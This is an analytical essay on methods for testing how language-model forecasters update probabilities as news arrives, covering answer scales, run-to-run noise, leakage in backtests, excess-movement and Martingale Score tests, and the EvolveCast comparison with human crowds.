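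- **Earlier forecasts.** When GPT 5.5 forecast each question afresh one day before it resolved, its accuracy was 31.2%, against 24.8% for the forecasts it had revised along the way. Its score, which takes the probabilities into account, did not improve significantly. The fresh runs also dealt with one question at a time, so some of the gain may come from closer attention.
- **Starting point.** All five models took over Qwen's weak first forecasts. GPT 5.5, Claude and DeepSeek improved by similar amounts, GLM by less and Qwen hardly at all. None got back to zero, even though the simulation reported their bad scores as questions resolved.

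Goel and colleagues conclude from the last test that agents stay anchored to bad first forecasts. That is plausible, but the test used their custom harness, whose prompt forbids agents to forecast a question again from scratch unless they find specific new evidence. An agent that followed this rule would leave a bad forecast in place whenever it found no such evidence. A cleaner test would drop the rule and tell the agent that the starting forecasts came from a weaker model.

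### The answer scale

EvolveCast has the model give its forecast as a whole number from 1 to 10, so the smallest update it can record is about ten percentage points. If a forecast should rise by 3 points, the model can only report no change or a change about three times too large. Superforecasters' updates averaged 11 points, so many of them would be lost or doubled on such a scale.

Fine distinctions between probabilities carry information in human forecasts. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into broad categories like those intelligence analysts use, and accuracy consistently fell.

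Asking for a percentage is better, but the model may still answer in coarse steps. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined how two open models rate their confidence in answers to knowledge questions from 0 to 100. Among the most likely numbers, multiples of five had 92% of the probability for one model and 94% for the other. Forecasts may differ somewhat from these ratings. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern.

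Rounding does the most harm near the extremes. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should move a forecast from 95% to 97.4%, but a model that uses only multiples of five has to stay at 95% or jump to 100%. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can lower a forecast of 100%. This is a problem in practice. When *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) asked four models whether cancer trials would run to completion, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials.

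A tester can get finer-grained forecasts by asking for one decimal place and averaging several runs. If three runs give 15% and two give 20%, the average is 17%. Averaging doesn't help when every run gives 15%, so a tester may want to count how many different values a model uses before starting a long test. The software can also limit the range of answers. Murphy's agent can't submit a probability below 2% or above 98%, so a series from it would stop changing near the end of many questions.

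### Separating noise from a response to news

A model asked the same question twice on the same day may give two different answers. If the two runs have different dates, this report noise looks exactly like updating. Lu and Zhang ran one small model twice on 500 questions, changing only the random seed. The two forecasts differed by 6 points on average, and for 12% of the questions they fell on opposite sides of 50%.

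Forecasts can look stable by some common measures and still be too noisy to show small updates. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected each of 6,075 forecasts from a model three times and found that about 96% of the variance was between cases and only 4% between repeats. If the same split held for probabilities with an overall standard deviation of 25 points, repeats would have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points. That much noise is negligible when ranking questions by likelihood, but it would hide a 3-point update.

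Averaging repeated runs reduces noise slowly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs on each date give the difference between two dates a standard error of 3.2 points. Detecting a 3-point update on a single question would take about 22 runs per date. Over 100 questions, five runs per date are plenty, because the standard error of the average update falls to 0.3 points. However, noise inflates some measures, such as movement (the sum of squared updates), even when they are averaged over many questions.

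The repeat runs need to use the same memory as the main test, since access to an old probability or a set of notes may make the answers vary less. If the agent keeps notes, the tester should save them and start every repeat for that date from the same copy. Repeating a whole simulation also captures differences from earlier dates, which can start small and grow. In FutureSim, separate runs of the same DeepSeek model drifted apart over time.

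A second control replaces the real news with articles that should not change the forecast, either because they are about something else or because they are balanced. Lu and Zhang gave their models five balanced articles per question, and the average forecast rose by 3 to 7 points. Their models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to stronger ones. Real news can mislead models too. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that recent articles sometimes made forecasts worse, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours.

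The third control changes only the date. In the earlier question about a government with a 30% chance of falling within 90 days, the forecast should drop to 16% by day 45 if nothing happens. EvolveCast changes the date and adds the news together, so it can't separate their effects. The table shows invented averages for this question on a day when a coalition partner threatens to leave the government.

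| What the model sees | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Day 1, news up to then | 30% |
| Day 45, nothing new | 20% |
| Day 45, balanced articles | 23% |
| Day 45, the threat to leave | 35% |

The threat raised the model's forecast by 12 points compared with the balanced articles. Comparing only the first and last rows shows a rise of 5 points, which understates the model's reaction. The model treated the threat as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, not the 1.3 that the 5-point rise suggests. Separately, the model lowered its forecast by only 10 points for the 45 quiet days, when it should have lowered it by 14.

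### Leakage

Waiting for events to resolve takes months, so most researchers use backtests, in which a model forecasts events whose outcomes the researchers already know. In a backtest, information from after the forecast date can reach the model, a problem called leakage.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If someone uses it in a backtest in 2025, the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have been known before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away.

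Search is a larger source of leakage. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's date filter to collect pages for 393 resolved questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some websites had updated old pages, shown new headlines beside old articles, or given wrong dates. A page can also leak by omission. For example, a timeline of US-Iran conflict up to 2025 that mentions no war reveals that none had started by 2024. On 93 questions with a page that revealed the answer, strongly leaking pages improved a model's Brier score (0 to 1 scale) from 0.24 to 0.11. Even when no page contains later information, the order of the results can leak it, because today's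 search engines rank old articles using what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff in 2018, the results prominently featured the virology institute that became famous in the pandemic.

Databases have the same problem. The US registry of clinical trials replaces a trial's planned number of patients with the actual number. Fezzi found that trials which stopped early had typically enrolled 47% of the planned number, so the enrollment field partly reveals the outcome, even though it looks like part of the trial's design.

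The model may also have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore this doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, instructed nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still forecast events from before their training cutoffs better than later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap. A comparison on the same questions from late 2024 suggests that the gap isn't just due to later questions being harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (on a scale of 0 to 1, where lower is better), against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data did not. DeepSeek was slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on events after both cutoffs. Reading the models' reasoning doesn't solve the problem either, because it rarely mentioned later events even when the forecasts benefited from them.

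Leakage is especially misleading in a test of revision because it can look like skill. Suppose a minister resigns in May, and an agent replaying March finds a sidebar about "the former minister". It raises its forecast of a resignation from 20% to 35%. When it replays April, another page hints at the same thing, and it goes to 55%. The agent then appears to have noticed weak signals early and revised in sensible steps. Knowledge from training instead gives the model a good first forecast that needs little correction, which was also the pattern among the most accurate human forecasters.

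Yuan and colleagues argue that comparing a model's forecasts before and after a news item largely cancels the effect of what the model knew from training. This holds only if that knowledge affects both forecasts equally, but a news item might help the model recognise the event. Even a constant advantage doesn't cancel when the change is measured in percentage points. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a forecast of 40% by 17 points, but if knowledge from training has already raised the forecast to 90%, the same evidence adds less than 5.

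The surest way to keep answers from leaking to the AI is to use questions that are still open. In a backtest, the events should take place after the model's release, because developers' stated training cutoffs are unreliable. Where that isn't possible, Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. News should come from a stored collection that dates each article by when a crawler saved it. Lu and Zhang did this, and found articles in their collection with claimed dates as late as 2029. FutureSim also uses stored news, and its search tool relies on a language model from mid-2025, so it can't rank articles by what mattered in 2026.

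A tester who needs the live web can add filters. Murphy's backtests use four layers:

1. The search engine returns only pages dated before the cutoff.
2. A language model reads each result and discards any that contains later information.
3. Tools that fetch data, such as share prices, stop at the cutoff date.
4. The software blocks web addresses that might show the answer to the question.

The second layer is essential because the search engine was Brave, which Goel and colleagues had rejected after it returned a page with the medal winners of an Olympic race nine days before the race in their simulation. In Murphy's audit, a different language model checked the results that had passed all the filters and flagged 21 of 1,377 (1.5%) as leaks.

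Although this rate is low, the 21 results were spread across 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent had searched the web, or 18%. The agent searches again on every date, so a series of forecasts has more chances to include a leak. If each of ten dates carried an independent 18% risk, 87% of the series would contain at least one leak. The real figure is probably lower because repeated searches tend to return the same pages, but a tester should report the share of affected series as well as the share of affected pages. The second layer of filtering also discarded 30% of the clean results, so an agent may seem slow to react because it never saw the news.

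The date-only control also helps detect leakage. A forecast that something will happen before a deadline should not rise when only the date has changed. If forecasts rise mainly on questions that later resolved "yes", leakage is the likely reason.

### Questions and dates

The human evidence comes mostly from questions on which little happened and forecasts could drift slowly towards "no". A test with only such questions would reward a model for cautious habits, so a good test should also include topics where decisive news comes all at once, such as court rulings, drug trials and sports matches. Both question sets should include events that can happen on any day before a deadline and events with a fixed date, because only events of the first type call for lower forecasts as time passes.

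Questions written from news articles need extra care because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. A set of such questions is likely to contain too many surprises, which favours models that make large updates.

The tester should fix the forecast dates before collecting any data. Choosing dates when big news broke would leave out the quiet weeks, in which a good forecaster confirms the old number or lowers it slowly. Counting back from the resolution date is also a mistake, because the forecast dates then depend on the outcome. If a government falls on May 3, one week before resolution is April 26, but if it survives until a June 30 deadline, one week before resolution is June 23.

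When agents choose their own forecast dates, as in FutureSim, a tester can see whether they notice that a forecast needs attention. But the resulting series are hard to compare, because models often revise different questions. In the starting-point test, all five models revised the same question in only 46 of 330 cases. A tester can require a forecast on every scheduled date and record any extra ones separately.

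A series should end when the answer becomes public, which can be well before the official date. Goel and colleagues discarded a question about which country would join the United States in a measles review in April 2026, because news reports had made the answer clear in November 2025.

### A protocol

The following test would take one person a few weeks with stored news, or about three months with live questions.

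1. Choose 100 yes-or-no questions on events after the model's release. Let half concern gradual developments and half sudden ones, with deadline and fixed-date questions in each half.
2. Schedule ten weekly forecast dates, and stop early only if the answer becomes public.
3. Store the news by crawl date, switch off the live web, and remove pages that show prediction market prices. An agent in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* found such a price and used it, and a series that follows the market measures the market's updating.
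4. On each date, give the model the question, the date, its last probability, its notes and access to the news so far. Ask for a percentage with one decimal place, and state that an unchanged forecast is acceptable.
5. Run each date five times from the same saved notes. Use the average as the forecast and the spread as the noise. Always carry the notes from the first run forward, so that nobody can pick the best one.
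6. On two randomly chosen dates per question, add three controls with five runs each: the new date with no news, the new date with unrelated articles, and the new date with balanced articles on the topic.
7. Ask for one fresh forecast per date without any memory, to show how far the model's past is holding it back or helping it.
8. Save every prompt, article and answer, and have a different model check the articles for leaks. Repeat the analysis without the affected series.

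If no question ends early, this comes to 5,000 main runs, 3,000 control runs and 1,000 fresh forecasts. Murphy paid about $250 for 2,000 runs of a search agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at that price the whole test would cost around $1,100.

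## Checking whether forecasts move by the right amount

Judging an update directly requires knowing how strong the news was, and experts often disagree about that. Some tests avoid this problem by using only the forecasts and the outcomes. They rely on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, a rational forecaster's updates average zero, whatever the forecaster already knows. If a tester can predict an AI's updates from its earlier forecasts, the AI is updating by the wrong amount.

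### Why updates should average zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a minister will resign this month. Tomorrow a parliamentary committee will decide whether to open an inquiry. Committees open one in 80% of cases where the minister later resigns and in 20% of cases where the minister does not.

The chance of an inquiry followed by a resignation is 16% (80% of 20%), and the chance of an inquiry without a resignation is also 16% (20% of 80%). The chance of an inquiry is therefore 32%, and an inquiry should raise the forecast of a resignation from 20% to 50%. The chance of no inquiry is 68%, and in that case the forecast should fall to 5.9%. The average of the two new forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 16% + 4% = 20%, which is the present forecast.

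This works for any kind of news. Multiplying the chance of a piece of news by the forecast after it gives the probability that the news arrives and the event happens. Adding up these probabilities over all the news that could arrive gives the probability that the event happens, which is the present forecast. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. A forecaster who expects to be at 30% next week should therefore be at 30% today.

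A forecast with this property can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. In the earlier example of a government with a 30% chance of falling within 90 days, the forecast has an 84% chance of drifting down to 16% by day 45 and a 16% chance of jumping to 100% because the government has fallen. The average is still 30%. A tester who left out the jumps would see forecasts that nearly always decline and might wrongly conclude that they started too high. Every series should therefore end with the outcome, recorded as 0 or 100%.

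### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the martingale property into a test of whether forecasts move too much. They measure movement as the sum of the squared updates in a series, with probabilities written as fractions, so a 20-point update adds 0.04. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast. This value is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10%, and zero once the answer is known. It is also the expected Brier score (0 to 1 scale) if p is right.

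When a forecast moves from p to q, a little algebra gives:

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

For a rational forecaster, q is on average equal to p, so the right-hand side is on average zero. The same holds for every update, so average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty over a whole series. If the series runs until the answer is known, all the initial uncertainty disappears, and this gives a simple rule:

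expected movement = p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the first forecast

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the rule with a forecaster who watches two coin tosses and predicts whether both will be heads.

| Tosses | Forecast series | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

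The average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75, although none of the four series has exactly that amount. The average would be the same for any question that starts at 25%, however the news arrives, as long as the forecaster is rational.

The question about Bashar al-Assad also started at 25%. The forecaster moved to 45% and then to 9%, and Assad was still president at the deadline, so the last entry is 0. The squared updates are 0.040, 0.130 and 0.008, which add up to 0.178, against an expected 0.188. The two numbers are close, but we can infer almost nothing about the forecaster from this. If Assad had lost power after the forecast of 9%, the movement would have been 0.998, even though the forecaster had made the same forecasts.

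A single series of forecasts is informative only if its movement is extremely large. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a movement above 2.69, which would take about eleven swings of 50 points each. Their numerical work suggests the true limit is closer to 1.31. There is no similar lower limit. In the government example, there is a 70% chance that the government survives, in which case a rational forecaster who updates daily lowers the forecast slowly to zero and the movement is only about 0.001. In the other 30% of cases, the movement averages 0.70, which brings the overall average to 0.21, as the rule requires.

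Because a few series contribute most of the movement, the test needs many questions. With 100 independent questions like the one about the government, a rational forecaster's average movement could easily range from 0.14 to 0.28, so an AI would have to move about 30% too much before the test could reliably detect it. Questions are more informative when evidence arrives steadily. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations of such questions, the test detected slight underreaction 63% of the time with 100 series and 25% of the time with 30. As a rule of thumb, they advise against using the test unless the total movement across all series is at least 3, which would take about 15 questions with starting forecasts of 30%.

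### What excess movement means

Excess movement is the average movement minus the average reduction in uncertainty. For a revision from p to q, this difference is (2p − 1)(p − q). Excess movement is therefore positive when forecasts below 50% tend to rise and forecasts above 50% tend to fall, and negative when forecasts tend to move further from 50%.

Overreaction has the first effect. In the table, three forecasters start at 20% and wait for the committee's decision about the minister. The second squares the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 4 counts as 16. The third takes the square root, so the same ratio counts as 2.

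| Forecaster | If there is an inquiry (32%) | If there is no inquiry (68%) | Average next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 50% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Overreacts | 80% | 1.5% | 26.6% |
| Underreacts | 33.3% | 11.1% | 18.2% |

The second forecaster overreacts whether or not there is an inquiry. There is little room to go below 5.9%, so the forecast is off by only about 4 points without an inquiry but by 30 points after one. The average next forecast is therefore too close to 50%. Excess movement is 0.040 for this forecaster and −0.011 for the one who underreacts.

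Forgetting old evidence also causes excess movement, and the effect can be much larger. In one simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, forecasters who raised every likelihood ratio to the power of 1.25 moved 27% too much. Those who weighted new evidence correctly but raised their previous odds to the power of 0.75, which pulls them towards even odds, moved 144% too much. An AI that makes a fresh forecast every week from that week's articles alone would have a similar fault. Its forecasts would jump around as it gained and lost information, but a calibration check would miss this. The forecasts could be perfectly calibrated, because 60% might be the right answer for someone who had seen only that week's articles.

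### Human forecasters move too much

Atanasov and colleagues applied the test to the forecasters in *Small steps to accuracy*. Those whose updates were smaller than the median averaged 0.006 of excess movement per question, which could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Those who made larger updates averaged 0.074, which is a lot given that a forecast of 25% has only 0.188 of uncertainty to resolve. Infrequent updaters had more excess movement than frequent ones (0.044 against 0.024), so revising often did not in itself make forecasts too volatile.

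Augenblick and Rabin used a larger set of Good Judgment data, with 3,408 people forecasting 291 events. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified. This excess is about 0.03 per series, similar to the figures from Atanasov and colleagues. It also persisted among people who made more forecasts than average, with a correlation of 0.71 between their excess movement in the first and second halves of the year.

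Some forecasts show little or no excess movement. On Betfair, a betting exchange, the odds during nearly 300,000 sports events moved only 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. The win probabilities that the website Fangraphs calculates during baseball games moved about 7% too little.

However, excess movement among people doesn't show that they overreacted to news. The forecasters in *Small steps to accuracy* answered 113 questions on average but revised their forecasts on only 43. On the other 70, the only movement is the jump from their single forecast to the outcome, so the test measures overconfidence instead of updating. If someone forecasts 10% for events that happen 20% of the time and never revises, the average movement is 0.17 when it should be 0.09.

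Overconfident final forecasts can't explain all of the excess movement, though. When Augenblick and Rabin left out the outcomes, the forecasts still moved 32% more than they should have. On deadline questions, leaving out the outcomes should have pushed the result toward too little movement, since it removes the sudden jumps and keeps the slow declines.

These results seem to conflict with the rerun simulation, in which most people would have improved their last forecasts by making larger updates. But a forecaster can move too much in total and still end up too close to the first forecast. This can happen in two ways:

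- **An overconfident start.** Someone starts at 10% on events that happen 30% of the time, and later moves to 20%. Movement averages 0.23, when the first forecast implies 0.09. Yet a larger update would have helped, because 20% is still too low.
- **A detour.** Someone starts at 40%, jumps to 60% after an alarming report, then falls to 20%, and 10% of the events happen. Movement averages 0.30 instead of 0.24. With updates 30% larger, the last forecast would have been 14%, which is better than 20%.

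The first case is probably more common in these data, because the average person made only two forecasts per question and a detour takes at least three. Telling either forecaster to make smaller updates would not help, because the first needs a better starting point and the second needs to ignore the alarming report.

To separate revision from overconfidence in the last forecasts, a tester can choose a date in advance, such as the halfway point of each question, and compare the movement with the reduction in uncertainty up to that date. If a question has resolved by then, its forecast on that date counts as 0% or 100%.

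### Noise looks like overreaction

Noise in the reported forecasts also creates excess movement. If the noise in each forecast is independent and has a standard deviation of s, it adds about 2s² to excess movement for every update.

Murphy measured how much repeated runs of the same agent differed on prediction-market questions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation averaged 9.4 points when the agent kept no structured notes and 3.0 points when it did. It fell similarly for Gemini 3 Flash, from 10.5 to 3.2 points, but rose slightly for GPT-5.4. The table shows what Gemini 3.1 Pro's two noise levels would add to a series of ten updates, including the jump to the outcome.

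| Noise in each run | Added excess movement, one run per date | Added excess movement, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 points | 0.177 | 0.035 |
| 3.0 points | 0.018 | 0.004 |

A forecast that starts at 25% has 0.188 of uncertainty to resolve. With 9.4 points of noise, an AI that reacted perfectly to the news would therefore seem to move its forecast almost twice as much as it should. Someone comparing the agent with and without notes might conclude that the notes had stopped it from overreacting, when they had only made its answers more consistent.

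These figures are rough. Murphy's runs did their own searches, so some of the variation comes from finding different articles. An agent that sees its previous forecast may also repeat part of its earlier error, and errors that persist from one date to the next add less movement. But noise differs between questions, and the formula squares it, so using the average understates its effect.

Augenblick and Rabin rejected noise as an explanation for their human results because the noise would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 points for forecasts near 50%, and about 8 points on average, which they thought implausible for people. For AI agents, 8 points is quite plausible, so a tester can't dismiss noise for the same reason.

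Averaging repeated runs reduces the problem, and a tester can estimate the remaining noise from the spread of the runs and subtract it. A tester can also take two independent runs on each date and multiply the update in one by the update in the other, instead of squaring either. For example, if the right forecast is 20% on both dates, one run might give 26% and then 18%, and the other 17% and then 23%. Squaring the updates gives 0.0064 and 0.0036, as if there had been real movement, but multiplying −0.08 by 0.06 gives −0.0048. Over many questions, the positive and negative products cancel out, leaving only the movement that both runs share. The uncertainty, p(1 − p), must also be calculated from both runs, by multiplying the forecast from one by one minus the forecast from the other.

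Whether to remove the noise depends on the purpose. Augenblick and Rabin point out that large random changes in beliefs are themselves a departure from rational updating. If users of an AI forecaster see only one run per day, the noise is part of the forecasts they get, and the uncorrected figure describes those forecasts. The corrected figure is better for measuring how the AI responds to news, and a tester can easily report both.

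Rounding matters less. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% changed movement by 0.1%, while rounding to the nearest 10% increased it by about 9%. With other kinds of evidence, rounding to the nearest 5% raised or lowered movement by up to 5%.

### The Martingale Score

Another test looks for a relationship between an AI's forecasts and its next updates. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line to many pairs of forecasts:

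update = constant + M × earlier forecast

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. If it is positive, high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.05, for example, a forecast of 90% would on average rise by 4 percentage points more than a forecast of 10%. A negative score means high forecasts tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

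He and colleagues used this score to study how a model's forecast changes while it reasons about a question, rather than when news arrives. They gave six models forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and asked them to think step by step. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which are now old. They tested each model without a system prompt, with a prompt to question its own views, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing view.

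All 18 combinations of model and prompt had positive scores, from 0.0018 to 0.0896 per reasoning step, and 15 of these scores were statistically significant. Telling models to argue only for their existing view raised the score for five of the six models, which is some evidence that the score measures what it should. When two copies of a model debated each other, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

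Higher Martingale Scores went with worse forecasts. In step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than that of always answering 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a worse one. He et al. conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy. The link remained when they controlled for the model, the prompt and other differences between set-ups, but they did not vary entrenchment on its own, so poor reasoning might cause both the entrenchment and the bad forecasts. The models were also barely better than chance on these questions, so the link may not hold for current models.

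A bigger problem is that He and colleagues took the probabilities from GPT-4o, not from the models under test. They asked GPT-4o for its own probability as an "independent third-party observer", so the scores partly show how GPT-4o responds to an argument. If it starts near 50% and becomes more confident as it reads more text on one side, the score will be positive even if the model that wrote the text had settled on its forecast at the beginning. GPT-4o also received all the steps at once, so later ones could influence its earlier ratings. Other AI judges and two human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, but this shows only that different readers respond to the text in similar ways. A tester can avoid the problem by asking the model itself for a probability on each date.

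The reasoning steps also add no outside evidence, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A model may grow more confident in its first opinion as it reasons and still overreact to a new article.

Noise affects this test too, by pushing the score down. When a forecast is high partly by chance, the next one will probably be lower, so the model appears to correct itself. If the underlying forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, 9.4 points of independent noise would give a rational AI a score of about −0.12, which is larger in magnitude than any of the positive forecasting scores above. With 3 points of noise, the score would be about −0.014. If GPT-4o's ratings were noisy, the real entrenchment may have been stronger than the reported scores suggest. The tester can solve most of this problem by running the model twice per date, using the first run as the earlier forecast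 in the regression and calculating the update from the second.

A score of zero doesn't rule out a steady drift. If an AI raises every forecast by 5 points whenever it reads more articles, the constant in the equation absorbs the change and M stays at zero. The tester should therefore also check that the average update is zero. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, each test was much better at detecting one kind of error. When forecasters started at 60% but should have started at 50%, checking the average update revealed the error in 52% of samples of 100 series, and the excess movement test did so in only 6%. When forecasters overreacted, checking the average update revealed the error in 3% of samples, and the excess movement test did so in 62%.

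*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used both excess movement and the Martingale Score, corrected for noise, to test five more recent models. In each round, the models chose experiments and then saw the results, with the aim of finding the best option among many, such as the best protein variant or reaction conditions. An AI judge again inferred probabilities from the models' reasoning, but a separate estimate based on the experiments they chose broadly agreed with the judge's (a correlation of 0.76).

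The models overreacted at every step, with positive excess movement and a negative Martingale Score, and the largest changes came when the first data arrived. This is the opposite of what He and colleagues found, most likely because these models were receiving new data. The models were choosing experiments rather than forecasting, so the result doesn't show that AI forecasters overreact to news. But it is a good reason not to infer from the earlier study that they underreact.

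### Passing without reading the news

An AI can pass all these tests while ignoring almost everything that happens. In a question set where 20% of the events happen, the program that answers 20% to every question makes no updates until the outcomes are known. Its movement then averages 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, which equals the 0.2 × 0.8 that the rule requires. If it instead used the correct base rate for each type of question, its forecasts would still show no drift, and its Martingale Score would be zero.

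Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who misses a piece of evidence will still pass the test, because their forecasts are rational for a person who never saw it. This helps when a tester doesn't want to call an agent irrational just because its search engine failed to find an article. But it also means that an AI can get a good result either by weighing news correctly or by not using it.

Errors can also cancel out. An AI that stays at 30% for all 90 days of the question about the government ignores the passing of time, but its movement over the whole series still averages 0.21, the correct amount. Splitting the series at day 45 reveals the mistake. In the first half, movement averages 0.080 and the reduction in uncertainty only 0.034, because the AI stays at 30% for the governments that survive, when it should have become more certain and dropped to 16% by day 45. In the second half, movement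 averages 0.130 and the reduction in uncertainty 0.176, because the AI's forecasts are too high.

Splitting the series would not expose an AI that lowers its forecast correctly as time passes but never reads the news. Its Brier score would be worse than a well-informed forecaster's, but hard questions or bad first forecasts can also cause a poor Brier score. To tell whether an AI missed news that should have changed its forecast, a tester needs to know how much the news changed other forecasters' forecasts, or how much it should have changed anyone's.

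## Comparing an AI's updates with a human crowd's

An AI that ignores the news can pass every test that uses only its own forecasts and the outcomes. Comparing its forecasts with those of people who followed the same questions can reveal the problem. If a crowd moves from 40% to 60% in a week and the AI stays at 40%, at least one of them has probably misjudged the news, though the comparison doesn't show which. In EvolveCast, the most direct test of this kind, Yuan and colleagues concluded that language models update too little. That may be true, but their measurements can't establish it, and tests of newer models against market prices have given more mixed results.

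### How EvolveCast works

Yuan and colleagues took 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all posted after October 2023 and each with at least 100 individual forecasts. They treated any human comment of at least 20 characters under a question as a sign that news might have arrived. They then searched Google for articles from the week before the comment and kept the one most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs, or about eight per question. When they checked 20 pairs by hand, 90% of the articles were relevant and newer than the question.

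The model forecasts each pair twice. The first prompt gives the date the question opened and no news. The second gives the article's publication date and its headline. The test compares the change in the model's forecast with the change in the crowd's between the same two dates:

model's change = p₁ − p₀

crowd's change = h₁ − h₀

Directional agreement is the share of pairs on which the model's change and the crowd's change have the same label (up, down or still). A stated probability counts as still only if it doesn't change at all. The main measure for comparing the size of the changes is the average of (model's change − crowd's change)². Closeness to the crowd is measured by the average of (p₁ − h₁)² − (p₀ − h₀)², where p is the model's forecast, h is the crowd's, and 0 and 1 mark the forecasts before and after the change. This average is negative if the model ends up nearer to the crowd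 than it began. Yuan and colleagues call it a change in calibration, but it doesn't take into account how often the events happened.

The tests covered three small reasoning models from the DeepSeek R1 series and the three base models they were built on. The table shows directional agreement for the reasoning models.

| Model size | One news item | All news so far | One item plus the crowd's forecast | Asked only "up, down or still" |
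|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 7 billion | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The base models did worse, at 0.22 to 0.26. Giving the two larger models more news or telling them the crowd's current forecast lowered agreement. All three did much better when they only had to name a direction. Yuan and colleagues infer that the headlines contained usable evidence but that the models could not turn it into sensible changes in probability.

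When the size of the updates was compared, all six models had a mean squared error between 0.023 and 0.027, which means a model's change typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 percentage points. All six models' forecasts also ended up further from the crowd's than they began.

### Does this show underreaction?

Choosing at random among up, down and no change matches the crowd one third of the time, however often the crowd moves. With stated probabilities, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model beat that by two percentage points and the 8-billion-parameter one by less than half a point. The other four models did clearly worse. Asking whether a model's updates are too small makes little sense when their direction has so little to do with the crowd's.

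The coarse 1-to-10 answer scale may explain part of the low agreement. If the crowd moves from 40% to 43%, a model with the same forecasts will probably answer 4 both times. The test then labels the model "still" and the crowd "up", and records a disagreement.

A different weakness of the measure of size is that it penalizes moving too little and moving too much equally. In the invented example below, a crowd changes its forecasts on four questions by +20, −10, +10 and −20 points. The slope, taken from a straight line fitted through zero, is the average change in the AI's forecast for each point of change in the crowd's.

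| AI's changes | Same direction | Average size relative to the crowd's | Mean squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10, −5, +5, −10 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.5 |
| +30, −15, +15, −30 | 4 of 4 | 1.5 | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| +10, +20, −20, −10 | 2 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0 |

The AI in the first row underreacts and the one in the second row overreacts, but their squared errors are equal. The AI in the last row makes changes of exactly the right average size, but they are unrelated to the crowd's. A tester therefore needs at least the slope and the directional agreement. *Hearsay or Fact?* points out that the main results of EvolveCast never directly compare how far the models and the crowd moved.

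The best evidence of underreaction in EvolveCast is that the two larger models chose "still" too often when asked only for a direction. But the probabilities they stated often moved when the crowd's had not, and seeing all the news made this worse. This pattern looks more like overreaction or noise.

### Rescaled probabilities and mismatched news

EvolveCast also measures the crowd on a different scale from the model. Yuan and colleagues take P, the probability the crowd gave to the correct outcome, and convert it:

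h = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = log₂(P / 0.5)

If the crowd is at 55%, P / 0.5 is 1.1, z is 0.14 and h is 53.4%. At 70%, z is 0.49 and h is 61.9%. So when the crowd moves 15 points, from 55% to 70%, h rises by only 8.5 points, and a model that copied the crowd exactly would seem to have overreacted by 6.5 points. Even when the crowd is certain of the right answer, h is only 73%.

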